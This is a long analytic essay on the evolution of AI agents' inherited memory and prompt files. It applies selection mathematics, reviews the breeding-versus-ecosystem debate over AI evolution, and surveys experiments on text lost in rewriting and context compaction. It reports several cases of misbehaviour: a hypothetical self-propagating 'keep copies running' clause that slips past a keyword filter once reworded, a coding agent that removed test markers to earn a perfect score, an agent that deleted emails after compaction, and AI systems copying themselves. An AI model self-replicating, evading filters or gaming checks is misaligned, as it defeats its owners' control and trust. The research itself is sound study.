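The break-even loss rate of 26.7 per cent applies only when a fifth of the agents have the clause. If q is the current share, the share in the next generation is

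q′ = 3q(1 − l)/(2 + q).

When the clause is very rare, nearly all the other agents leave two copies, so the clause spreads only if a carrier leaves more than two copies that still have it. This requires 3(1 − l) > 2, or a loss rate below one third, and above that rate the clause dies out. As the clause spreads, carriers compete more with other carriers, so their advantage over the average agent shrinks. The share of agents with the clause eventually settles at 1 − 3l, which is 70 per cent for a loss rate of 10 per cent and 10 per cent for a loss rate of 30 per cent.

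The chemist Manfred Eigen found a similar limit for molecules that copy themselves. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) describes Eigen's error threshold as the number of mutations per unit of a molecular chain above which the chain can't reliably pass on information. In the rule's simplest form, a favoured sequence lasts only if its reproductive advantage multiplied by the proportion of accurate copies is more than 1. The clause's advantage is 1.5, so it lasts only if 1.5 × (1 − l) > 1, which gives the same limit of one third.

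Eigen's rule also limits how long a goal can be. Suppose a goal is useless if any of its sentences is missing, and it loses each sentence independently with probability u. With an advantage of 1.5, the goal can be about 40 sentences long if u is 1 per cent, but only seven if u is 5 per cent. A one-line goal can therefore survive rewriting that would destroy a detailed plan. Independence is a doubtful assumption for language models, which may drop a whole paragraph at once or restore a missing sentence that the rest of the text implies.

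The threshold creates a paradox for early life. With a high mutation rate, selection can maintain chains of only about 100 units, but the shortest known instructions for an error-correcting enzyme are far longer. Agents avoid this problem because they can copy text exactly from the start, and their text comes near the threshold only when a model rewrites it.

Whether an entry spreads depends on the total loss between one copying and the next. If a model revises a memory file every night and has a 1 per cent chance of losing a particular entry each time, the chance of losing it over 30 nights is 26 per cent. If the owner clones agents once a month, a rare entry with the clause's advantage would then spread, though slowly. At 2 per cent a night, the monthly loss would be 45 per cent and the entry would disappear. Researchers have begun to measure such losses.

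### When rewriting also adds the clause

A model that sometimes deletes a clause may sometimes write it into a file that never had it. Let c be the chance that this happens to a copy of an agent without the clause. Then

q′ = [3q(1 − l) + 2(1 − q)c]/(2 + q).

With the original ten agents, a loss rate of 40 per cent and a creation rate of 10 per cent, the share rises from 20 to 23.6 per cent instead of falling to 16.4. It eventually settles at 29 per cent. No loss rate is now high enough to eliminate the clause, because even a population with no carriers would have it in a tenth of its files after one round.

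Most of that 29 per cent would occur without selection. If carriers left two copies like every other agent, the share would settle at c/(l + c), or 20 per cent. An observer who found the clause in 29 per cent of the files might conclude that it spread because it was useful, but the model's writing habits alone would produce more than two thirds of that figure. Heritability also falls, to 1 − l − c, or 0.5, because an agent without the clause can now have copies with it.

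*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found a balance of this kind in a simulation. Each user chose a language model and an attitude for their assistant, and tended to imitate users who were doing better. Each choice also had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing to a random alternative. The population kept fluctuating around an equilibrium rather than becoming uniform.

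Real rewriting isn't random, which makes its effects harder to separate from those of selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of language models that repeatedly rewrite computer programs, points out that when selection is also at work, it is hard to tell whether programs converge because they perform well or because the model tends to write them that way. A control population can help. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), whose agents shared the same model and differed only in their system prompts, included a control that removed and replaced agents at random, regardless of profit. Any trend in the control must come from rewriting or chance, so selection can explain only the difference between the control and the population under selection.

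### Perfect copies that selection ignores

Selection favours a stated goal only if the goal changes what the agent does and that behaviour leads to more copies. Either condition can fail even when the file is copied perfectly.

Hintze's experiments include a simple case of the first failure. A very small language model writes out a program, which then trains the next model on the program's own text, and mistakes in the writing act as mutations. The first program was almost all working code, and every mistake that appeared was fatal. Hintze then added comments, which the computer copies but never runs. In one descendant, "ever" in a comment had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error. The error could not help or harm its carriers because it didn't affect how they worked.

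A goal in a file is like the comment if the scaffold never loads it, or if the model reads it and disregards it. If the model follows the goal only some of the time, selection is proportionally weaker. For example, if carriers act on the clause 30 per cent of the time, and acting on it produces one extra copy, they leave 2.3 copies on average instead of 3. The highest loss rate at which a rare clause can spread then falls from 33 to 13 per cent.

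The second link fails when the agent pursues its goal but the number of copies depends on something else. An agent told to keep copies running might ask its owner for more every day, but if the owner buys only as many as the workload needs, carriers and other agents will leave equal numbers of copies. An owner annoyed by the requests might even run fewer copies of the carriers. Boudry and Friederich mention a related idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that evolution is more fully Darwinian when success depends on an individual's own characteristics than when it is an accident.

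A goal can also spread without helping its carriers. Owners clone whole folders, so a clause about staying in operation might sit next to excellent notes on tax law and become common because owners want the notes. The clause would then have a positive covariance with the number of copies, which counts as selection under the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the equation to track changes in traits that developers did not target when training models. To find out whether the clause itself affected copying, an experimenter would have to delete it from some folders, leave the tax notes in place and compare the number of copies.

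### Breeding or natural selection

The Price equation applies in the same way whether an owner chooses which agents to copy or agents copy themselves without permission. The goals that spread may be completely different in the two cases, and several researchers disagree about which case better describes current AI.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks began this dispute in 2023 by arguing that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that selection will tend to make them selfish and keen to dominate. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify why some individuals reproduce more than others, so they apply to a dog breeder's kennel as well as to a jungle. Breeders made many dogs meek by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated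 if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might select AI for lethality.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, which have already evolved in very simple digital organisms.

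The clause about keeping copies running would spread in an ecosystem where agents launched their own copies. If a breeder read the files and disliked the clause, agents carrying it might leave one copy each instead of three, and their share of the population would fall from 20 to 11 per cent in a generation.

*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry, 2026) classifies the current evolution of system prompts as domestication, because people define the tests that prompts must pass and control which versions reproduce. Boudry classifies the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly modifies a coding agent and keeps a collection of the results, the same way. The agents rewrite themselves, but their scores on human-made coding tests largely determine which ones have descendants.

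Müller and colleagues object that this picture assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weights model or an agent template, and one company may select for obedience before a later platform selects for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people with different preferences is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a common plan. Such variety should also make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type.

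Boudry's reply convincingly identifies the selectors but is less convincing about what they notice. Boudry and Friederich themselves explain that Darwin distinguished methodical breeding from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. An owner who clones the most helpful assistant without reading its files is selecting unconsciously. Each such choice may be sensible, yet a clause in those files that nobody chose can spread along with the useful notes.

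Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding cattle for milk doesn't make them harder to control, but breeding AI for intelligence may. Boudry answers that decades of selection for better chess programs haven't made them harder to control. The chess comparison seems weak for agents with a command line, since a chess program can't copy itself or edit its instructions, however well it plays.

According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any incomplete attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Text files could show the same effect. If an owner's software rejects every file that contains the words "keep copies running", a rewritten version that asks the agent to "ensure continuity of service"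 will get through, and rewriting produces such variants even when nobody intends to evade the filter. Boudry accepts this argument for AI that has gone feral, but expects a lasting contest that neither side finally wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's essay with a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under full human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, which they think opens a path from breeding to an ecosystem. Given the stakes, they want regulation before the danger is certain.

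Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected animals by outward behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but breeders might also have missed rare failures, so it does not answer that point. Owners can read inherited text, which gives them an advantage over breeders and over anyone who inspects weights. However, the text only shows them the stated goal, and they still have to infer from behaviour which goal the agent pursues.

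Boudry's larger objection is that the "goals" of AI systems are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no wish to survive, unlike the drives of evolved animals. Genes have interests only in the sense that their effects influence how common they become. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no such feedback, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This may be true of a hosted model's weights, but it is less clearly true of an agent's files. If an owner keeps or deletes agents according to how they behave, whether a clause in those files survives depends on the behaviour it produces, even though the clause, like a gene, has no wish to survive.

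Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and mainly disagree about how close that danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose making this measurable by checking a deployed system for five properties: whether it can create new instances, whether prompts, memories or other parts persist from one instance to the next, how variants arise, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for system prompts and memories. These records would provide most of the data needed for the Price equation, namely which agent was copied from which, how many copies each agent left, and what changed between copies.

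### Agents that direct their own evolution

Humans and blind competition can act as selectors, but so could an agent that writes several versions of its own instructions, tests them and keeps the best. Boudry and Friederich anticipated this and argued that an intelligent system's plans for its own evolution would be no more blind than human breeding. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines the possibility mathematically.

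In their model, an individual chooses between two actions, and only one of the two succeeds in any generation. The first succeeds with probability p, and a line of descendants chooses it with probability f. Because everyone faces the same conditions at once, a line that always chose the same action would eventually die out. The best policy is to match the odds, with f equal to p. The growth that a line loses by having the wrong f is

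p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)].

Lo and Zhao then change p from 0.4 to 0.6, when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a line, so the population adapts only as the rare line takes over. Under Lamarckian evolution, the other individuals also learn, closing a tenth of the gap between their behaviour and the new best each generation and passing on the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, they first generate a variant that closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and then also learn. The Darwinian population needs about 145 generations to reduce its lost growth to 1 per cent of the starting value, while the Lamarckian population needs 22 and the agent-directed one only 6.2.

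The ranking depends partly on the model's assumptions, because every variant in it moves in the right direction, and learning must be fast enough to beat selection. The Darwinian result is more general. According to Lo and Zhao's formula, making the better line ten times rarer adds about 28 generations in this example, and if no individual starts with the better behaviour, selection can't introduce it. Mutation could, but their model leaves it out. For agents' files, a model can add a missing clause when it rewrites the file, which the creation rate c represented above.

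Lo and Zhao find that an agent that judges its variants by the wrong standard approaches the wrong target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and testing more variants only gets it there sooner. They cite a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect made-up tool use. Foresight in selection therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome, even if Boudry and Friederich are right that it makes evolution less blind.

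Selection on real outcomes can correct the error, but slowly. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 when the right value is 0.60, Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that the shortfall the evaluator measures halves in less than one generation, while the population's true shortfall eventually halves only about every 68 generations. Recovery also requires some line to have kept the right behaviour throughout. If every agent had replaced its instructions with the higher-scoring version and nobody had saved the old ones, selection would have no better version to favour.

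## Experiments in which text is rewritten many times

The calculations so far used invented rates of loss and creation. Researchers can measure real ones by having a language model rewrite a text, giving the result to a fresh copy of the model, and repeating this many times. If nobody chooses between versions, any consistent change must come from the rewriting, so these experiments measure the transmission term of the Price equation without the selection term. The random replacement of agents in the simulated market was meant to do the same for a whole population.

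### Transmission chains and iterated learning

In a transmission chain, each participant receives only what the previous one produced, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) traces the design to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's 1932 book *Remembering*. A long chain can reveal a bias too small to notice in a single retelling, because each participant adds a little more of it.

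In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains in which each member weighs the message against prior expectations according to the rules of probability. Their theory of iterated learning predicts that the message will drift towards those expectations.

Suppose agents pass on notes about whether their owner likes short or long reports. Before reading a note, each agent gives "short" a probability of 0.8. A note conveys its writer's belief correctly 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, an agent that reads "short" should then give "short" a probability of 97 per cent, while an agent that reads "long" should give "long" only 69 per cent. Assume that agents adopt each belief as often as these probabilities indicate. If the first writer knows that the owner likes long reports, the chance that the nth reader believes the opposite is

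0.8 × (1 − 0.53ⁿ).

This is 37 per cent for the first reader, 57 for the second and 77 for the fifth, and it approaches 80 per cent, the prior expectation. It would approach the same figure if the owner liked short reports, so the late notes contain almost no information about the owner.

Perez and colleagues are wary of assuming that language models have expectations as people do. They look only for values at which a text stops changing, and this search doesn't require a theory of how the model reasons.

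### Eight agents and a 300-character note

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of what agents learn survives when they pass it on in short notes. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The state of two of the lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) indicates how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the player has made one further move in between. If the player doesn't complete the operation within three moves, the game ends. The screen explains none of this, so the player has to infer the rules from how the lamps change and when games end.

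Each attempt at a game, which Liu calls a life, earns between zero and five marks. Every life starts from a different layout, so rules help the next player but a memorised list of moves does not. The rules of each game fit into 300 characters. The model Liu used to check the games reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of lives with such a summary and in 0.6 per cent without one. An agent that fails therefore probably lacks knowledge of the rules rather than the ability to use them.

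Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor. Over the last four lives, all six models scored lower in the chain. The shortfall ranged from 19 per cent (GPT-6 Astra) to 48 per cent (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what the single agent had gained from its history. For four of the models, the chain ended up about where the single agent had been after four lives, and for the other two it ended up lower.

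The loss was largest in games that a model could only just learn. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on the 13 games that it could solve alone within two lives, but 1.01 marks on the 23 that took it more than four lives or it never solved. Weaker models lost most on games that the strongest models found easy. Liu concludes that a better model moves the loss to harder problems instead of removing it.

People may do better. Liu adapted the design from a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people learned unfamiliar video games about as well as individuals who had unlimited lives. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Liu's players got a new layout every time and many of the rules took more than one life to discover.

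### What causes the handoff loss

Unlike a single agent, a chain of this kind brings in a new agent each time, limits the record of the past to 300 characters, and has each writer work from the previous note instead of the original events. Liu used two more conditions to separate these differences. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives and no note. In the other, each new agent played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could consult the complete record.

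Let M be the score of the single agent, F the score with the full record, C the score with notes written from the record, and R the score in the ordinary chain. The handoff loss is then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The first bracket is the number of marks lost by changing the agent, the second the number lost by compressing once, and the third the number lost by compressing repeatedly. Liu ran all the conditions on the ten games where each of three models had lost the most.

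| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Whole loss | Share due to repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 40% |

The two strongest models did no worse when a fresh copy replaced the agent that had gone through the events, and fresh copies of GPT-6 Astra did slightly better. Most of the two models' loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Terra lost slightly more from a single compression, probably because it is worse at summarising a full record.

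These games give an exaggerated picture, because choosing the ones where a chain did worst also favours chains that had bad luck. Over all 56 games, writing each note from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or 61 per cent, so repeated compression was still the main cause of the loss.

In the twelve games where Liu graded both kinds of note for GPT-6.1 Sol, late notes written from the record contained 47 per cent of the rules, compared with 24 per cent for ordinary notes of the same length, so length alone doesn't explain what the ordinary notes left out. Liu's explanation is that a rule which takes several lives to discover is at first only a set of scattered observations. A writer who doesn't yet see why an observation matters leaves it out, and the next agent can't combine it with its own observations.

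### The half-life of a fact

Liu graded each note by having another model answer multiple-choice questions about the rules using only that note. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so 89 per cent of the time. When a note lacked a fact, the next note supplied it 14 per cent of the time.

If a lost fact never came back, the chance of its surviving n rewrites would be 0.89ⁿ. The half-life is the n at which this reaches one half:

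ln 0.5 / ln 0.89 ≈ 5.9,

or about six rewrites. A fact in the first note would have a 44 per cent chance of lasting until the eighth.

In the experiment, agents could rediscover lost facts. If q is the share of facts that a note states correctly, the share in the next note should be

q′ = 0.89q + 0.14(1 − q).

This settles at 0.14/(0.11 + 0.14), or 56 per cent. Liu observed that the share rose from 30 per cent in the first note to about 50 per cent in the fifth, then stayed there. The formula gives only 48 per cent for the fifth note and 53 for the eighth, so the gap is smaller than the 56 per cent limit suggests. These figures are averages, and the games differed widely. In those about machines, such as the one with the dials, GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes contained only 17 per cent of the facts.

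The 89 per cent figure probably overstates how well the model preserves text, because each writer had just played the game and might have relearned a fact it would otherwise have dropped. An agent revising an old memory file often has no fresh evidence to draw on.

About 6 per cent of the facts in late notes were wrong. These errors reappeared in the next note 60 per cent of the time and were corrected only 16 per cent of the time.

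While it was rare, the clause about keeping copies running could withstand a loss of up to one third between one copying and the next. One rewrite loses 11 per cent, three would lose 30 per cent, and four would lose 37 per cent. If goals were as fragile as these facts, the clause could spread with three rewrites per copying but would die out with four, unless the model sometimes wrote it back in.

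### Instructions lost in compaction

Liu's agents had to discover what they passed on, but an owner's instructions are already in words, so an agent only needs to keep them. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied side constraints, their term for instructions that limit how an agent may carry out a task, such as an order to delete nothing without permission. Removing a side constraint leaves the task unchanged but changes which actions are acceptable.

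Their first experiment imitated a reported incident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted its owner's emails. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model from OpenAI, looked through an inbox and suggested what to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the scaffold compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

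Only 25 of the 100 summaries still contained the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent). Fidelity was therefore 25 per cent if measured by how many summaries kept the instruction, and 70 per cent if measured by how many sessions passed without deletions. The second figure is higher because an agent may wait even after its summary has lost the instruction to do so. The 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five wordings of the message telling the agent to continue, so they are probably not 100 independent tests.

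In one session that Wang and colleagues show, the summary also changed the task. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

For a broader test, they placed one of 15 constraints at the start of a long history of chat, tool use or web research. They used 50 histories of each kind, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. After each history was summarised, another model checked whether the summary still contained the constraint. On average, 17 per cent of constraints survived. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its results ranged from 6.7 to 98 per cent depending on the kind of history. The chat histories were unusually hard because each joined more than a hundred separate conversations. But in a test with 126 constraints that people had written into real reports of software problems, no method preserved more than 28.6 per cent.

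Constraints survived much better in short tool-use histories, with up to about 90 per cent surviving when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. Summaries of longer histories were roughly the same size, so they had less room for each constraint. Most summarisers also preserved a constraint better if it came near the end of the history. Preferences about the content of an answer tended to survive best, and rules about how to reach the answer survived worst.

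Engineers usually ask for summaries that preserve the objective, the state of the work and the next steps. A summariser given this request will tend to keep the task and drop the limits on it. This is a form of mutation bias, the direction in which rewriting pushes a text when there is no selection. It is worrying for inherited goals because an agent could keep pursuing a goal after losing the restrictions that made it acceptable.

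Where an instruction is stored matters as much as how well a model summarises. A constraint typed into the chat has to be kept in the summary to survive compaction, but the same constraint in AGENTS.md does not, because OpenClaw gives the model a fresh copy of that file on every turn. If every compaction preserved 17 per cent of the constraints in the chat, about 3 per cent would survive two compactions. However, the experiment compacted each history only once, and an instruction that is already in a short summary may be easier to keep the next time.

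### A memory that vanished in one rewrite

A single rewrite can remove almost all of a text, though an average such as Liu's 89 per cent might suggest gradual loss. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that worked through tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, while a language model rewrote its whole memory of useful strategies at each step. By step 60 the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite reduced the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no memory.

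Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse and argue that any method in which a model rewrites the whole text carries the same risk. One case isn't enough to estimate how often it happens, but a 1 per cent chance per rewrite would make a collapse more likely than not within 69 rewrites, or about ten weeks of nightly revision. The case also shows why it is unsafe to assume that each sentence of a goal is lost independently. OpenClaw's limit on nightly removals would have blocked this rewrite.

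They also describe a slower tendency, brevity bias, in which methods for improving prompts favour short, general ones. Their example comes from work by Gao and colleagues on prompts for testing software. Repeated improvement kept producing nearly the same instruction, to write tests that check whether the code behaves as expected, without the details that would have helped with a particular program. Since those methods also select among prompts, this example alone doesn't show how much of the generality comes from rewriting.

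### The direction of change

Perez and colleagues studied rewriting without selection. They started with 20 human-written texts and ran five chains of 50 rewrites from each, for every combination of six models and three tasks. The tasks were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. At each step, software measured how toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable), positive, difficult and long the text was.

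To find attractors, they predicted the value of a property after 50 rewrites from its value in the original text, using a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If the same rule applied to each further block of 50 rewrites, the value would approach I/(1 − s). They call this limit the attractor's position and define the attractor's strength as 1 − s. For example, if texts that start at a positivity of −0.5 end at 0.3, and texts that start at 0.5 stay there, then s is 0.2 and I is 0.4, so the attractor is at 0.5 with a strength of 0.8.

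The slope s is the same measure as heritability, with the original as the parent and the fiftieth version as its descendant. A strong attractor therefore means that differences between the originals have mostly disappeared by the end of the chain. Random changes could also erase the original's influence, so this alone doesn't prove that the model made the texts converge. The evidence for convergence is more convincing when the final texts are also alike.

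Toxicity passed both tests and had the strongest attractors of the four properties, with the texts' toxicity scores quickly settling in a narrow range near zero. Attractors were generally stronger when the task allowed more freedom, so continuing a text erased more of its original character than rephrasing it did. If persona files change in the same way, an agent that was deliberately made rude would lose its rudeness early, especially if its instructions invite it to develop the file as it likes.

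Some properties changed in different directions depending on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. With both Llama3 models, positivity settled around two values instead of one. Henrich and Boyd's argument requires a case like this, which the straight-line method can't represent because it always yields a single position.

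The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have other attractors. Testing long chains is probably still necessary. On one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first rewrite but much more toxic after nine.

Repeated rewriting can also distort facts in less orderly ways. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell onto a passing car worth £50,000. When the second language was Thai, the tenth version said that a bus received a $50,000 fine. In the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. The number remained through every rewrite, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and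 then to compensation, so a test that only searched the final text for "50,000" would have missed these errors.

When news articles were translated repeatedly, their factual accuracy fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. Mixing two models in one chain made French translation slightly worse than using either model alone, while for Thai the mixed chain's result fell between those of the two models. Moving an agent back and forth between models therefore won't necessarily average out their errors.

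Changes to computer programs can be counted more exactly, because software can compare the programs' structure. In *Mutation Without Variation*, language models changed small programs for steering an agent around a grid. Each chain of rewrites had 300 steps, and every valid change was kept. The main test ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 87 per cent of them, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures. An older method, which replaces random parts of a program, produced about 143 structures under the same conditions. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

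The study describes this as convergence, but it could also be accurate copying. When the request was for "a small mutation", a chain contained only 1.7 structures on average, so most chains never left their first structure. Chains that started from different programs could therefore have stayed different for all 300 steps. Heritability depends on whether separate chains end up alike, and counting the structures within each chain doesn't show that.

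If a model produces few new structures, selection has little variation to act on, and the spread β in Henrich and Boyd's terms is small. The number of structures varied widely by model, from as few as one in 300 steps for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning. That comparison used one chain for each model and request, so the exact ranking may change with more chains.

### The wording of the request

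The same Gemini model that had produced 1.7 structures on average produced 140 when asked for "exploratory modifications". The mutation rate of a text therefore depends partly on the request, so an owner can change the rate without changing the model's weights.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use language models to simulate societies, found a similar effect in prose. It repeated an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning decayed faster. The difference between these chains and chains whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible was not statistically significant.

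The p-value for the last comparison was 0.079, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the two kinds of chain may well differ. The main finding is still a good reason to be cautious about any single figure for fidelity. An agent revising its memory is usually asked to make it useful or concise, and might preserve less than an agent asked for accuracy in an experiment.

Liu, however, found that better wording hardly helped. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, its ordinary chain scored 1.65 marks. Asking each writer to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one raised this only to 1.98. Asking for a ledger of what the writer had confirmed, ruled out or left open gave 1.57.

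The two findings are compatible, because a request can make a writer take more care with information it has but can't restore information it never received. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their summarisers had the complete history, and calling an instruction "an important constraint" raised its survival rate from 9 to 22 per cent in one test. Asking the summariser to preserve constraints also helped, though it still lost more than 60 per cent of those in the chat histories.

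### Copying, keeping the record and writing longer notes

Exact copying avoids the loss from rewriting. Liu's agents that received the full record did about as well as the agent that had played the games, so text can pass on nearly everything a strong model has learned. But those records covered at most seven short games. An assistant that works for years would fill its context window and have to leave something out.

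Longer notes recover part of the loss. When the limit on GPT-6.1 Sol's notes was raised from 300 to 600 characters, its score on the difficult games rose from 1.65 to 2.48. With a limit of 1,500 characters it reached 3.83, but 3,000 brought no further gain. Liu suggests that longer notes help because they have room for observations that the writer can't yet explain.

Letting the writer consult the record raised the score to 3.47 with only 300 characters. Keeping the record takes storage, but the next agent still has only a short text to read. Liu therefore recommends that scaffolds keep the original record and write every new summary from it. OpenClaw already keeps that record, but its summariser can receive only a limited amount of text, so very long histories would need a more selective method.

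Wang and colleagues' summarisers lost more instructions when the history was longer, which is a problem for this advice. A writer that reads the whole history may learn more from it but overlook the owner's instructions. Their remedy is a small model that reads only the user's messages and adds any constraints to a list, which the scaffold attaches to each summary. The lists contained between 90 and 95 per cent of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50 per cent, compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent.

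Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' method, a model writes only the new memory entries, and ordinary code adds them to the existing ones and merges duplicates. With this method, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 76.2 per cent of a set of AppWorld tasks, compared with 67.3 per cent when the model rewrote the memory in full and 63.7 per cent without any memory. OpenClaw's nightly process divides the work between model and code in much the same way.

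When text has to be rewritten, less randomness helps keep it accurate. Mohamed and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. With the temperature near zero, the accuracy of translations through French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed steady.

All these methods also make mistakes last longer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding harmful advice to the memory of an agent that labelled financial documents. When one update in five was bad, the agent was still more accurate than without a memory, but when every update was bad it became less accurate. The preserved memory also lowered accuracy without any sabotage, from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent, when the agent learned as it worked and had no correct answers to check itself against.

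## Experiments that separate what the text carries from what the weights carry

Rewriting experiments measure how much a text changes on its way to the next agent, but not how much that agent's behaviour depends on it. Biologists face a similar problem when young birds resemble the adults that raised them, because those adults usually supplied the genes too. To separate the two influences, they move eggs or chicks between nests in a cross-fostering experiment. A trait probably comes from genes if the moved birds share it with their genetic parents, and from the nest if they share it with their foster parents.

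The equivalent of moving eggs between nests is to give the same text to different models, and different texts to the same model, as many times as the experimenter likes. But moving an egg doesn't remove all of the mother's non-genetic influence, because the egg already contains her hormones. Similarly, if a model wrote an agent's memory, some of that model's habits may remain in the text after another model takes over.

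### The same files on three models

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, avoided this weakness by writing the files themselves. They gave three open-weights models the same persona, an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. The agents then made decisions in 12 regulated fields and had to defend them when someone pushed back. Each model also did the same task without the persona and memories. The models had the rules of the job in both conditions. The table shows how often the final decision followed those rules, in rounded figures.

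| Model | Without the files | With the files | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 |

Only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant. Gemma went from the least compliant of the three models without the files to the most compliant with them, so the effect of the text depended on the weights. The earlier formula for an agent's score, W + T + e, therefore needs another term for the combination of weights and text. A difference between two persona files might be heritable among agents that run on Gemma and have no effect on GLM.

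These effects are small, partly because all the models already followed the rules more than nine times in ten. Moving the files between GLM and DeepSeek made no significant difference to the overall rate of compliance, and Kang and colleagues count this as preserving the agent's identity. However, two models can have the same overall rate and still break the rules in different situations.

Asking the agents about their commitment would not have revealed this. Every model in every run declared a strong commitment to the rules before seeing a scenario, yet with the files in place they still broke the rules in 3 to 6 per cent of runs. Adding a note telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values were the same made no clear difference.

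### A trading task that measures goal drift

An agent shows goal drift when it departs from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures this in a stock-trading simulation. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm, and its system prompt instructs it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The available stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so the agent can't serve both. It also receives news articles and emails that encourage it to pursue the other goal but don't order it to change.

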